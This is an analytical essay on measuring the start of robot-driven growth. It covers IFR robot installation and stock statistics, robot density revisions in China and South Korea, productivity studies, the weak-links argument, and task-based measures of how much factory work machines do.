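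The mix could also begin to change before onset. By the time machines can do all the work, firms may have spent years building automated plants and adding capacity in capital goods, with people still doing much of the labour. Binder gives this as a reason the real transition could be shorter than the modelled one. A growing machinery share therefore could not date the onset by itself, but it would be a reason to investigate how the machines are made.

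## What do counts of robots show?

People often cite robot counts as evidence that automation is speeding up, although robots would be only a small part of an automated chain's output. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has compiled these counts in much the same way for three decades, so it is possible to work out how they would behave if growth became robot-driven, and how they could mislead.

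### How the IFR counts robots

The IFR relies on reports from most large robot makers, not on factory inspections. The makers report how many robots they supplied during the year, by country, customer industry and application. National associations send their own figures, which the IFR uses to check the makers' reports and fill gaps. Christopher Müller, who directs the IFR's statistics, describes the method in *World Robotics 2025* and says the data cover almost all suppliers (Müller, 2025). However, the Chinese association can legally report only its own members' figures, so the total could miss a fast-growing Chinese maker that neither belongs to the association nor reports to the IFR. This gap matters because China now installs more robots than the rest of the world combined.

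The IFR also accepts shipments in place of installations. A robot shipped in December can therefore count toward that year's total even if it then spends months in a warehouse or with the firm that builds it into a production line.

The count includes only reprogrammable manipulators that move in at least three axes under automatic control and can switch to other uses. It omits arms that a person steers by remote control, equipment that only loads a particular machine tool, machines that place parts on circuit boards, and automated warehouse shelving. It also omits machine tools, such as computer-controlled lathes, because they are not manipulators, though they do much of the cutting in metal factories.

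Mobile robots count as service robots, a separate category. If a mobile robot carries an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot. Humanoids have had a separate survey since early 2026. These rules are suited to measuring the size of the robot market, but less suited to detecting the onset of robot-driven growth. A mine with self-driving trucks and excavators could run with almost no people and add nothing to the stock of industrial robots.

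The stock is an estimate. Japan's association works out its own figure, but for every other country the IFR assumes that a robot works for 12 years and then leaves service at once. If I is the number of robots installed in a year, the stock S at the end of year t is

S(t) = I(t) + I(t−1) + … + I(t−11)

The stock therefore changes by I(t) − I(t−12) during a year. The retirements in this formula are the installations of 12 years earlier, not observed retirements.

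The evidence for a 12-year service life is thin. Müller explains that a pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested the true figure might be closer to 15 years, but that recent low-cost robots probably last less than five. He considers a full survey of robots in use unfeasible for the foreseeable future.

Inzonex's *Industrial robot installations worldwide*, a second-hand list of IFR figures, gives 526,000 installations in 2021, 553,000 in 2022, 541,000 in 2023 and 542,000 in 2024. By a rough calculation using these figures, if every robot lasted only five years, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 2.8 million instead of 5 million. It would still have grown by about 8% that year, compared with the official 9%. The number of robots in use is therefore quite uncertain, but its recent growth rate is much less so.

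Suppliers report between January and about May, and the IFR publishes world totals in late September. Some national figures come out earlier. In June, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) put American installations at 38,000, and the September release raised this to almost 38,500. Revisions of that size would not hide a change in growth regime. A bigger problem for early warning is the wait of almost nine months after the end of the year.

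### The figures for 2025

The IFR rounded the world totals it released in September 2026. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*, a Turkish newspaper report on the release, has more exact numbers, and the IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) has exact numbers for the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use at year's end | 4,664,000 | 5,080,000 | 9% |
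| Industrial robots installed during the year | 542,000 | 603,000 | 11% |

On these figures, about 187,000 robots dropped out of the count in 2025.

The stock of robots now takes about eight years to double, which is longer than it used to take. Process Online's *World robot utilisation up 12%* reports growth for 2019 that implies a doubling time of about six years. IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022) put the stock at about 3.5 million at the end of 2021, so growth can also be compared over longer periods.

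| Period | Growth of the stock per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| End of 2018 to end of 2021 | at least 11% | at most 6.5 years |
| End of 2021 to end of 2025 | about 10% | 7.4 years |
| 2025 | 9% | 8 years |

Robot-driven growth should shorten the time the robot stock takes to double, but that time has lengthened. This is mainly because annual installations barely changed between 2021 and 2024 while the stock kept growing.

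The jump in installations in 2025, which might mark the end of that plateau, came almost entirely from China, which installed 354,000 robots, up from 295,000. Installations in the rest of the world rose less than 1%, from about 247,000 to 249,000. A worldwide change in what robots can do would probably have raised demand in more places, although China could well be the first place where such a change appeared.

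Installations can also be compared with forecasts. In September 2025 the IFR forecast 575,000 installations for that year, and the actual number was 5% higher. It forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year between those two years. Errors of 5% are not unusual for such forecasts, but 1.2 million installations in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, would be far outside the usual error.

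### Installations would react before the stock

Suppose that installations did double every year from 2026, and that retirements rose from 200,000 to 300,000 a year by 2028.

| Year | Installed (millions) | Retired (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of installations | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 0.60 | 0.19 | 5.08 | 11% | 9% |
| 2026 | 1.21 | 0.20 | 6.09 | 100% | 20% |
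| 2027 | 2.41 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 100% | 36% |
| 2028 | 4.82 | 0.30 | 12.77 | 100% | 55% |

Installations show the new pace in the first year. The stock still includes millions of robots from the earlier, slower years, so its growth rate climbs gradually towards 100%. Even in the third year, it is only about halfway from its old rate to 100%.

If installations doubled every year, it would matter little in practice whether an observer watched installations or the stock, because stock growth of 20% would attract attention by itself and the IFR publishes both series on the same day. Watching installations helps more when the acceleration is milder. If installations grew by 30% a year from 2026, and retirements reached about 420,000 a year by 2030, the stock would grow by 12% in the first year and by only 21% in the fifth. An observer who applied a 30% threshold to the stock would detect the acceleration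 many years later than one who applied it to installations.

The assumption about retirements in 2030 follows from the 12-year rule, because robots installed in 2018 will leave the statistics then, whether or not anyone has scrapped them. The IFR reported that installations in 2021 were 22% above those of 2018, which puts the 2018 figure at about 424,000. That is more than twice as many robots as dropped out in 2025, so installations have to keep rising to keep the stock's growth from slowing further.

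Installations are noisier, however. In 2021 they rose by 31%, enough to pass a 30% threshold, as firms placed orders they had postponed during the pandemic. Over the next three years they rose by 5%, fell by 2% and then hardly changed. A rule based on a single year would have wrongly dated the start of robot-driven growth to 2021. Requiring three such years in a row, as the definition of onset does for the output of an automated chain, would have prevented this mistake, but it would also delay the detection of a real onset by two years.

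### The newer kinds of robot

Industrial arms are an old product, so if a new kind of robot started the loop, the first sign might appear in counts of other robots. Some of those counts are growing extremely fast. Epoch AI estimated 2025 production for five kinds of robot and calculated doubling times from the trend since 2022. The last column converts these into yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
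|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuums | about 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

The figure for arms is probably too optimistic. IFR installations rose from 553,000 in 2022 to 603,000 in 2025, about 3% a year, which implies a doubling time of 24 years. Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, before the IFR released its total for 2025, which explains why Epoch AI's count is lower but not why its trend is faster. Growth in 2025 alone would imply a doubling time of six and a half years, because the series is so uneven that the result depends mostly on which years are used.

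Epoch AI calls the humanoid trend anomalous for two reasons. First, going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots cannot yet do much useful work, so current sales are a poor guide to how fast sales would grow once firms bought them to do a job. Epoch AI trusts the quadruped trend more. Customers use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics. The cheapest models now cost around $1,600.

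Other sources support the second reason. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* summarises a report by the market research firm Interact Analysis, according to which only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world applications. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026), which covers the same report, adds that most of those projects were small trials, driven largely by government subsidies, strategic investments and supply chain partnerships. Carmakers were among the keenest early users, but the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that they had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

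There isn't even agreement on how many humanoids exist.

| Source | Humanoids in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | full-size robots sold for commercial and professional use |
| Omdia | 13,317 | deliveries |
| Epoch AI | about 16,000 | production |
| Interact Analysis | more than 20,000 | production |

All About Industries reports the figure from Omdia, another market research firm. The IFR's first number for humanoids, from *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), covers only robots taller than 140 cm. According to Reuters, it excludes consumer and military models, and a robot must look human-like to be counted but doesn't need legs.

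Even this narrow count includes many robots that produce nothing. The IFR says the 7,000 were intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, but Bieller told Reuters that research institutions and companies generating training data for AI bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. The criteria also require autonomous operation, although the IFR says in its release that humanoids often need a remote human operator.

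Counts of humanoids differ so much between sources that comparing them could produce a false alarm even if nothing has changed. Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. If that is right, the year's growth will be about 4.5-fold measured from Interact Analysis's figure and almost thirteenfold measured from the IFR's. The IFR's figure comes from its service robot report, which is based on a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year and includes no estimate for the rest of the industry.

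The humanoid trend still has some value as evidence. Epoch AI notes that humanoids are spreading faster than many products did at a comparable stage, and that makers have had little reason so far to build highly automated production lines. Today's purchases are unproductive, but robots that gather training data may help produce the software that makes later robots useful.

It will also become clear fairly soon whether the trend continues. If production quadrupled every year from 16,000, it would pass a million in 2028, more than the IFR expects for all industrial robots that year. Epoch AI does not expect this. Its scenario for a sudden rise in demand starts at the end of 2027, with about 200,000 humanoids produced a year and growth already slowed to a doubling every nine months. A shortage of precision reducers could also limit production. Even a million humanoids a year would not meet the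 definition of onset if people still did most of the work of producing them.

### Units, value or work?

A count gives every robot equal weight. A new arm that sorts mixed parts by sight counts as one robot, and so does a ten-year-old arm that repeats a single weld. An arm that runs three shifts counts the same as an arm that runs one, though it may do three times the work. Robots in a closed factory stay in the IFR's stock until their 12 years are over. The stock could therefore keep growing in a deep recession while robots did less work.

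Adding up different kinds of robot makes the problem worse. In Epoch AI's five categories, the arms that weld cars and handle parts make up about 1% of the units, and robot vacuums and drones make up nearly all the rest. Any total that included vacuums and drones would mostly follow the market for household gadgets.

An index could instead weight each robot by its price or by the work it does. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In the first year, customers buy 600,000 arms at $30,000 each and 16,000 humanoids at $50,000 each. In the second year, they buy 10% more arms at the same price and four times as many humanoids at half the price. The average humanoid does a tenth as much work as an arm, because most humanoids are in laboratories.

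| Measure | Growth in the second year |
|---|---|
| Number of robots | 18% |
| Value at each year's prices | 14% |
| Value at first-year prices | 22% |
| Work done | 11% |

Value at current prices can hide growth, because a loop in which robots make robots should drive prices down. If the price halved each time the number sold doubled, the value of sales would never grow. Holding prices at their first-year level solves this, and statistical offices do the same to measure real output. But it gives a lot of weight to any product that was expensive when new, as humanoids are in the example. Neither measure would reflect software changes that made existing robots more useful.

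A work-weighted index would rise if robots became more productive, even if their number and price stayed the same. In the example, if the humanoids became as productive as the arms during the second year, growth in work would jump from 11% to 20%. Of the four measures, this index is the closest to what matters for onset, because the loop depends on how much human work machines replace.

This measure is also the hardest to compile. The IFR asks suppliers where their robots go and for what purpose, but suppliers often don't know how many hours a robot runs after the sale. Even data on load capacity, a crude guide to what an arm can do, cover only the German market. A statistician would also need to convert robot hours into human hours, which is straightforward for a welding arm that took over a welder's job but much harder for a robot that does something nobody did before.

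A fixed-price index would be easier, because the IFR already calculates average robot prices for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000, and the two measures already give different record years, since the number of robots installed was still 2% below its peak. The most practical improvement would probably be a fixed-price index together with a yearly survey of a few thousand robots that records whether each one is running, for how many hours, and how often a person has to step in.

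The breakdown by customer industry may be the most useful part of the IFR's data for dating the onset. It has separate classes for mining, basic metals, industrial machinery, electricity supply and construction, which are all parts of the supply chain that would have to reproduce itself. Rapid growth in robot installations in all of these at once, and not just in car and electronics plants, would be better evidence than the same growth in the world total. But the IFR's confidentiality rules could hide the beginning of that growth. When fewer than four companies report sales in a class, the IFR moves the figure into a broader or unspecified class, and the first robots able to work in mines or on building sites might well come from only two or three makers.

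## Why has heavy robot use in South Korea and China not produced explosive growth?

South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, and China has the most robots overall, about 2 million. Industrial output in both countries has still grown at ordinary rates, so a large number of robots is not enough to start robot-driven growth. Growth has stayed ordinary because the robots do a narrow range of tasks in factories that still depend on people.

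### Robots per worker

*Robot density* is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table gives the densities as first published in the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* and *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
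| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

China's reported number of robots per worker fell by almost two-thirds in 2024, taking it from third place in the world to 22nd, because the calculation used a much larger number of workers. China's stock of robots grew that year, to 2,027,000, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* (2024) put China's manufacturing workforce at around 37 million, but dividing the 2024 stock by the new density gives about 122 million workers.

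The old count of Chinese manufacturing workers was much too low. ameliakmichael's *China's Robot Density is Overstated* traces it to a line in the Chinese yearbook that covers only "urban non-private units", which employed 35.8 million people in manufacturing in 2023. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) counts 114.3 million people in industrial companies at the end of that year. That figure includes mines and utilities and leaves out workers outside companies, so it need not match the 122 million exactly, but it does show that China never overtook Germany and Japan in robot density.

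The revision changed the level of China's robot density far more than its growth rate. On the old basis, density rose 24% a year, from 246 in 2020 (IFR, *China Aims for Global Leadership in Robotics with new 5-year Plan*) to 470 in 2023. The growth rates that the IFR published with its new figures imply a rise of 22% a year, from about 78 in 2020 to 142 in 2023. Using the wrong workforce figure would therefore have had little effect on estimates of growth but would have made comparisons between countries badly misleading.

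South Korea's robot density fell by 13% in 2025, and the IFR gives no reason. The country has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019, which suggests a stock of roughly 370,000 under the 12-year rule. For density to fall that much, either more than 75,000 robots dropped out of the count in a year when 30,000 were added, or factory employment grew by about 14% in one year. Neither is plausible, so the IFR probably changed its employment data for South Korea too.

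These revisions also affect the world average. IFR describes 152 as a new peak, although it had published 162 for 2023. Any threshold based on density would need to name the IFR edition and preferably the source for the number of workers. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* lists the sources behind the older figures, which include labour force surveys, national yearbooks and ministries.

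### Output beside density

The next table compares growth in robot density with growth in manufacturing output. The output figures are approximate averages from official production indices, and China's figure also covers mining and utilities.

| | Density, growth per year | Output, growth per year, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20% (2020–2025) | about 5% |
| South Korea | 7% (2019–2024) | about 2% |
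| Germany | 5% (2019–2024) | about −2% |
| Japan | 5% (2019–2024) | about −2% |
| United States | 4% (North America, 2020–2025) | about 0% |

Factory employment changed by only a few percent in these countries over the period, so output per worker changed in much the same way as output. In China, industrial companies employed 0.8% fewer people in 2023 than in 2018, according to the census, so nearly all the growth came from productivity. Production indices capture quality improvements poorly, and German manufacturing did somewhat better measured by value added. Even so, none of the five countries came close to growing 30% a year.

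China's robot stock doubled within three years, a rate of at least 26% a year, while its industrial output grew about a fifth as fast. If the number of robots had determined how fast output grew, the two growth rates would have been much closer. The comparison can't show how much the robots contributed, because China was also rapidly building factories, roads and power stations.

South Korean installations have stayed flat for six years at the highest robot density in the world. This is another sign that the loop is missing, because installations should rise with the stock in a system that uses its robots to make more robots. If installations stay flat, the stock will eventually stop growing. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) cites Samantha Mou, an analyst at Interact Analysis, who says that markets with many robots tend to expand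 more slowly than markets with few. This pattern is consistent with buyers having already automated the easy jobs.

### Robots are a small part of industrial capital

American factories employ about 12.7 million people, so a density of 323 robots per 10,000 workers means about 410,000 robots. Buying them new at the average price of $31,000 calculated earlier would cost about $13 billion. American manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so robots make up about 0.24% of the total. If tooling, safety fences and programming tripled the cost of each robot, the share would still be about 0.7%. At South Korea's density, American factories would have 1.35 million robots, and the share would be about 2.3% at the tripled cost.

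Standard growth accounting converts this share into an effect on output. If capital receives half of value added, and doubling the number of robots adds 0.7% to capital, output gets a one-time increase of about 0.35%. The calculation assumes that a robot contributes about as much as it costs. The studies described below find larger effects, but they are still far smaller than robot-driven growth would need.

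### Robots work in few industries and do few tasks

Chinese electronics factories installed 96,400 robots in 2025 and carmakers 78,900, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Together they installed half of the country's new robots that year. Worldwide in 2022, about half of new robots handled or loaded parts and about a sixth welded. These jobs suit a robot arm because the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times a day.

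The industries that would have to expand most in Binder's fully automated economy differ from those that use the most robots today. Construction alone makes up about a fifth of output in that economy, and today's robot arms do almost no construction work. Doubling the robots in phone and car factories would do little to speed up the building of new factories.

China's latest figures are a partial exception. Installations in metal and machinery factories rose by 44% in 2025, to 78,700, almost as many as in the car industry. These industries should surge first if the loop begins, but one year of fast growth in purchases is weak evidence, as the worldwide jump in 2021 showed. Installation figures also don't show how many people the factories still need.

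### People still make, install and repair the robots

South Korea has about nine factory workers for every robot, and China has about 52. Many more people work outside the factories that use the robots. Specialist firms called integrators turn a bare robot arm into a working production cell by designing grippers, programming movements and connecting it to other machines.

Robot integration is hard to expand quickly. *'평균 영업이익 2억' 로봇 SI기업, 중요성 커지는데 현실은 '영세'* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on an industry survey, describes integrators that earn an average operating profit of only about 200 million won a year (roughly $150,000), lack staff and have to develop a custom solution for each site. If each installation took half a person-year of such work, the 600,000 robots installed worldwide in 2025 would have occupied 300,000 people for a year. After five yearly doublings, installation alone would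 need 9.6 million people. The half-year figure is invented, but with any fixed amount of skilled work per robot, the number of workers needed would double each time installations doubled.

A country can also use many robots without being good at making them. South Korea ranks last among six countries in the competitiveness of its manufacturing-robot industry, according to a Korean research institute's study reported in 김 (2026), *로봇 강국 한국의 민낯…보급은 세계 1위, 산업 경쟁력은 최하위*. A country can reach the world's highest robot density by buying robots designed and built elsewhere, which adds little to closure.

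### What robots did for productivity

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels made the best-known estimate of how robots affect productivity by comparing industries in 17 countries, including South Korea, between 1993 and 2007. Industries that adopt robots may be improving for other reasons, so Graetz and Michaels also predicted adoption from the kinds of work each industry did before robots spread, such as how many hours went into occupations that robots could later take over.

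"Robots at Work" estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. This comes to about 5% over fourteen years, during which the number of robots per hour worked rose by more than 150%. The effect is far larger than the robots' share of capital would suggest, so either robots were worth much more than they cost or the method did not remove every other cause of growth. The paper also reports signs that additional robots brought smaller gains, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would require gains that grew or at least held steady.

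Those data end before China became the main buyer of robots and before modern machine learning. Later studies follow individual firms. *Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, 2021) used a survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% within four years. Firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt robots, and the researchers tried to correct for this.

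A gain of that size for one firm does not carry over to a whole industry. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, but they expanded at the expense of competitors, and employment across the industry tended to fall. Even if every manufacturer gained 25%, that would be less than one year's growth at the onset threshold, and it would happen only once.

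*How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang, 2022) found that in China, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered workers' employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. Because the study compares workers with more and less exposure, it does not measure how robots affected China's total output. But it is strong evidence that the robots are in use and replacing human work, even though industry has grown at an ordinary pace.

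### Weak links

Suppose welding accounts for 10% of the cost of a product. If robots halve the cost of welding, the product becomes 5% cheaper. If welding becomes free, the product becomes 10% cheaper, and further progress in welding can't lower its cost any more because all of the remaining cost comes from the manual steps.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the whole economy on this idea. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when that becomes cheaper. The model's key assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so doing more of one task is a poor replacement for doing too little of another.

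An example with ten equally important tasks shows the effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

Y = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

where y₁ to y₁₀ are the amounts done of each task. All start at 1, so output is also 1. Machines then take over some of the tasks and do much more of them, while people do the same amount of the others as before.

| Tasks done by machines | Machines do 10 times as much | 100 times as much | Unlimited amounts |
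|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9 of 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

South Korean and Chinese factories have improved some tasks enormously, but every task still done by people limits the growth in output. Suppose machines do nine of ten tasks, and people do the tenth, which accounts for 10% of total cost. If the machines become ten times as productive, output rises only 5.3-fold, and the manual task's share of cost rises to 53%. Output would rise tenfold only if the last task were automated as well. If the machines instead become 100 times as productive, the manual task takes up 92% of the cost.

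The example keeps workers in their old jobs, which makes the limit too strict. If everyone whose task was automated moved to the tenth task and did it equally well, people would do ten times as much of it. Output with the hundredfold machines would then be 53 instead of 9.2. Binder's twentyfold figure assumes that workers can move like this, but Lee doubts it would be easy.

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Almost all growth up to 2023 in the total factor productivity of American private business (output relative to the combined input of capital and labour) would have disappeared. Automation has therefore kept productivity growing for seventy years without causing explosive growth.

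In their simulation of the future, growth speeds up slowly, with output 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. They call the paper very preliminary, and the one weakness they single out is that they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. The simulation also bases its pace of automation on the past, when each new machine usually took over a narrow set of tasks. A robot that could learn most manual jobs would break that pattern.

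The usual reply to the weak-links argument is that full automation removes the weak link, as in the last row of the table. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in one of their three scenarios machines eventually do everything, capital receives all income and growth becomes explosive. In another, a few tasks stay manual forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them. The disagreement is about how soon machines could do the last tasks, and past robot use provides little evidence about that. Output per person is much the same in all three scenarios for the next 75 years, so at the pace Jones and Tonetti assume, an observer could not tell from total output for decades which path the economy was on.

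### What density would look like at onset

By a rough calculation, South Korea has about 2% of the robot density it would need for its factories to run with very few people. If people did one twentieth of today's manual work and robots did the rest, each replacing four employees as in Binder's model, there would be nearly five robots for each remaining worker, or about 47,500 per 10,000 workers. The exact target depends on how capable the robots are and how much of the work other kinds of machine do.

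A whole country would not have to reach such a density before the loop began, either. A country with 10 million factory workers and 400,000 robots has a density of 400. If a new automated chain added 40,000 robots and almost no workers, national density would rise to 440. Laying off 9% of the workforce would have the same effect without adding a single robot. Density can also rise while firms buy fewer robots. Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* reports that Italy's density grew by 3.8% in 2025 while installations fell by 11%.

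National robot density therefore can't establish or rule out onset. Density would be more informative if measured separately for each industry in the supply chain, alongside employment and output. If density in mining, metals and machinery rose several-fold while output grew and employment held steady, machines would probably be taking over work that now limits growth. The output figures would also show whether density had risen because factories were closing.

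## How much factory work is done by machines, and how much output comes from factories without workers?

The definition of onset depends on how much human work production needs, which robot counts don't measure. The share of factory tasks that machines do, or the output of factories that run without workers, would be better evidence. But a task share depends heavily on how the tasks are listed and weighted, and most figures for workerless factories come from companies promoting their own plants.

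### One factory, several scores

In an invented factory, people used to do five tasks. Robots have since taken over the welding.

| Task | Hours a week before the robots | Hourly wage | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | 600 | $20 | Robots |
| Loading parts | 100 | $20 | People |
| Inspection | 100 | $25 | People |
| Repairs | 100 | $35 | People |
| Production planning | 100 | $40 | People |

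Robots do one task in five, so the factory is 20% automated by number of tasks. It is 60% automated if tasks are weighted by the hours they used to take, and 50% if they are weighted by wages. The percentage depends as much on how the tasks are listed as on how they are weighted. If the list split welding into six tasks, robots would do six tasks out of ten, and the factory would be 60% automated by number of tasks.

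The robots' share of hours can be based on the hours they run or the hours people would need for the same job. If the robots weld three times as fast as people did, they run for only 200 hours a week, which is a third of the 600 hours that people and machines now work in total. The 60% figure is based on the hours people would need, and estimating those becomes guesswork once nobody has done the job by hand for years.

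Most job lists describe what workers do, so automated tasks eventually drop off them. A new survey of this factory's workers would find loading, inspection, repairs and planning, plus one new task, looking after the robots. Machines do none of these five, so the score would be zero. If robots then took over the loading, the score would return to 20%, even though machines would be doing work that once took 700 of the 1,000 hours. A measure based on updated lists could therefore stay flat for decades while machines took over one job after another. To avoid this, the measure would have to keep the tasks and weights of a base year, much as a price index keeps a fixed basket of goods.

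### Surveys, task lists and labour hours

The best-known estimates of how work is split between people and machines come from surveys of employers. The World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) put people's share of task hours at 71% and machines' at 29%. It forecast that machines' share would reach 42% by 2022 and more than half by 2025. The Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018) gives the exact forecast for 2025 as 52%.

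The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) counts tasks that people and technology do together as a third category. According to the summary *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, employers said people mainly did 47% of tasks, technology mainly did 22%, and the two shared 30%. They expected an almost even three-way split by 2030.

Whether the 2018 forecast came true depends on how one counts tasks shared by people and machines. The machines' share fell from 29% to 22% if shared tasks count as human work, but rose to 52%, exactly as forecast, if they count as machine work. The two surveys aren't really comparable, since the earlier figures are shares of hours and the later ones are shares of tasks.

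These figures are also executives' estimates for all kinds of work, including office work. The World Economic Forum notes in its preface that the 2025 edition covered more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers, but the survey left out small and informal businesses. Assembly's *Lights-Out Automation* cites a study from the late 2010s which found that people did 72% of manufacturing tasks. The consultancy A.T. Kearney carried out the study with Drishti, a start-up that sold software for manual assembly lines and so had a commercial interest in the result.

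Official surveys usually ask firms whether they use robots. About 2% of American firms did between 2016 and 2018, according to the Census Bureau. Here too, the result depends heavily on whether firms are weighted by employment. In the French data described earlier, about 1% of manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed about a fifth of manufacturing workers. A yes-or-no question also counts a workshop with one robot arm the same as a car plant with a thousand, so the answers would barely change if existing users bought ten times as many robots.

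Researchers who want more detail often use O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations. It does not give the share of tasks that are automated, so researchers have to judge for themselves which tasks machines could do, and their judgements differ. O*NET also leaves out most of the work that machines have already taken over, because it describes jobs that people hold.

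Measuring labour hours per unit of output does not require a list of tasks. When a machine takes over a job, the hours fall and stay lower, even after people have forgotten the job existed. Official figures put output per hour in American manufacturing at roughly its level in the early 2010s, so the total shows no sign that machines are rapidly replacing human work. Hours per unit can also fall because a factory starts buying parts it used to make, or because AI directs its workers better, as in the boom that could precede onset. Hours are still the best of these measures for dating onset, provided that the count includes hours worked at suppliers.

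### The work that a self-reproducing industry would need

Binder has used O*NET more narrowly, to identify the kinds of work machines would have to do for industry to reproduce itself. He starts with the fully automated economy from his earlier calculations, in which construction, machinery and metals are far larger than they are today. He then finds the occupations those industries employ, splits each into the activities O*NET lists, and weights every activity by the number of people who perform it. He sorts the activities by what a machine would need in order to do them.

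| Kind of work | Share | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | over half | Nothing, or AI without a body |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and AI controls on the same machines |
| Reading instruments, measuring, looking | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones or four-legged robots |
| Manual work | 33% | Robots with arms or hands |

The remote work is mostly routine record-keeping, paperwork and coordination. Many jobs that come up in debates about automation, such as teaching and nursing, hardly appear, because an industry does not need them to build more of itself.

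About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything around the machines. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and 18% is mostly installation, maintenance and repair. That last group is only about 6% of all the work, but it is probably the hardest to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

Binder assumes that AGI already exists and thinks that robot bodies mostly would not hold it back. He guesses that today's machines, controlled by AGI, would fail at a few percent of tasks, mainly working by touch where nobody can see, routing cables and other floppy parts, and the most dexterous handling. The definition of onset allows 5% of today's human work to remain, so a few percent is close to the limit, and a modest error in his guess could change whether the condition is met.

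The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more doubtful about dexterity. He argues that human skill depends on a rich sense of touch, with about 17,000 receptors in the hand, which current robots aren't designed to reproduce. Binder replies that people with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass, and that people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld. These examples are good evidence that much manual work does not require a human hand, but weaker evidence about speed and reliability, because the people in them have human judgement and may take longer.

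The percentages are also less precise than they look. Activities are weighted by the number of people, so one that takes ten minutes a week counts as much as one that takes all day. Binder sorted the activities himself and says he has not graded the construction tasks one by one. The exercise is most useful for showing where the difficult work is, and for that it does not matter much whether manual work is 33% or 40%.

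### What robots do reliably now

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, examined what robots can do without AGI. It covered robots that perceive their surroundings and make decisions, which excludes most industrial robots, since they repeat programmed movements. The review graded five industrial tasks in February 2026.

| Task | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking items of varying weight and fragility | In production use | Over 99% reliable in warehouses |
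| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Severe limits in the lab | Success with easily reached sockets; nobody has tried the whole task |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Severe limits in the lab | Usually three to five times slower than a person |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positions one type of plank while a person does the screwing |
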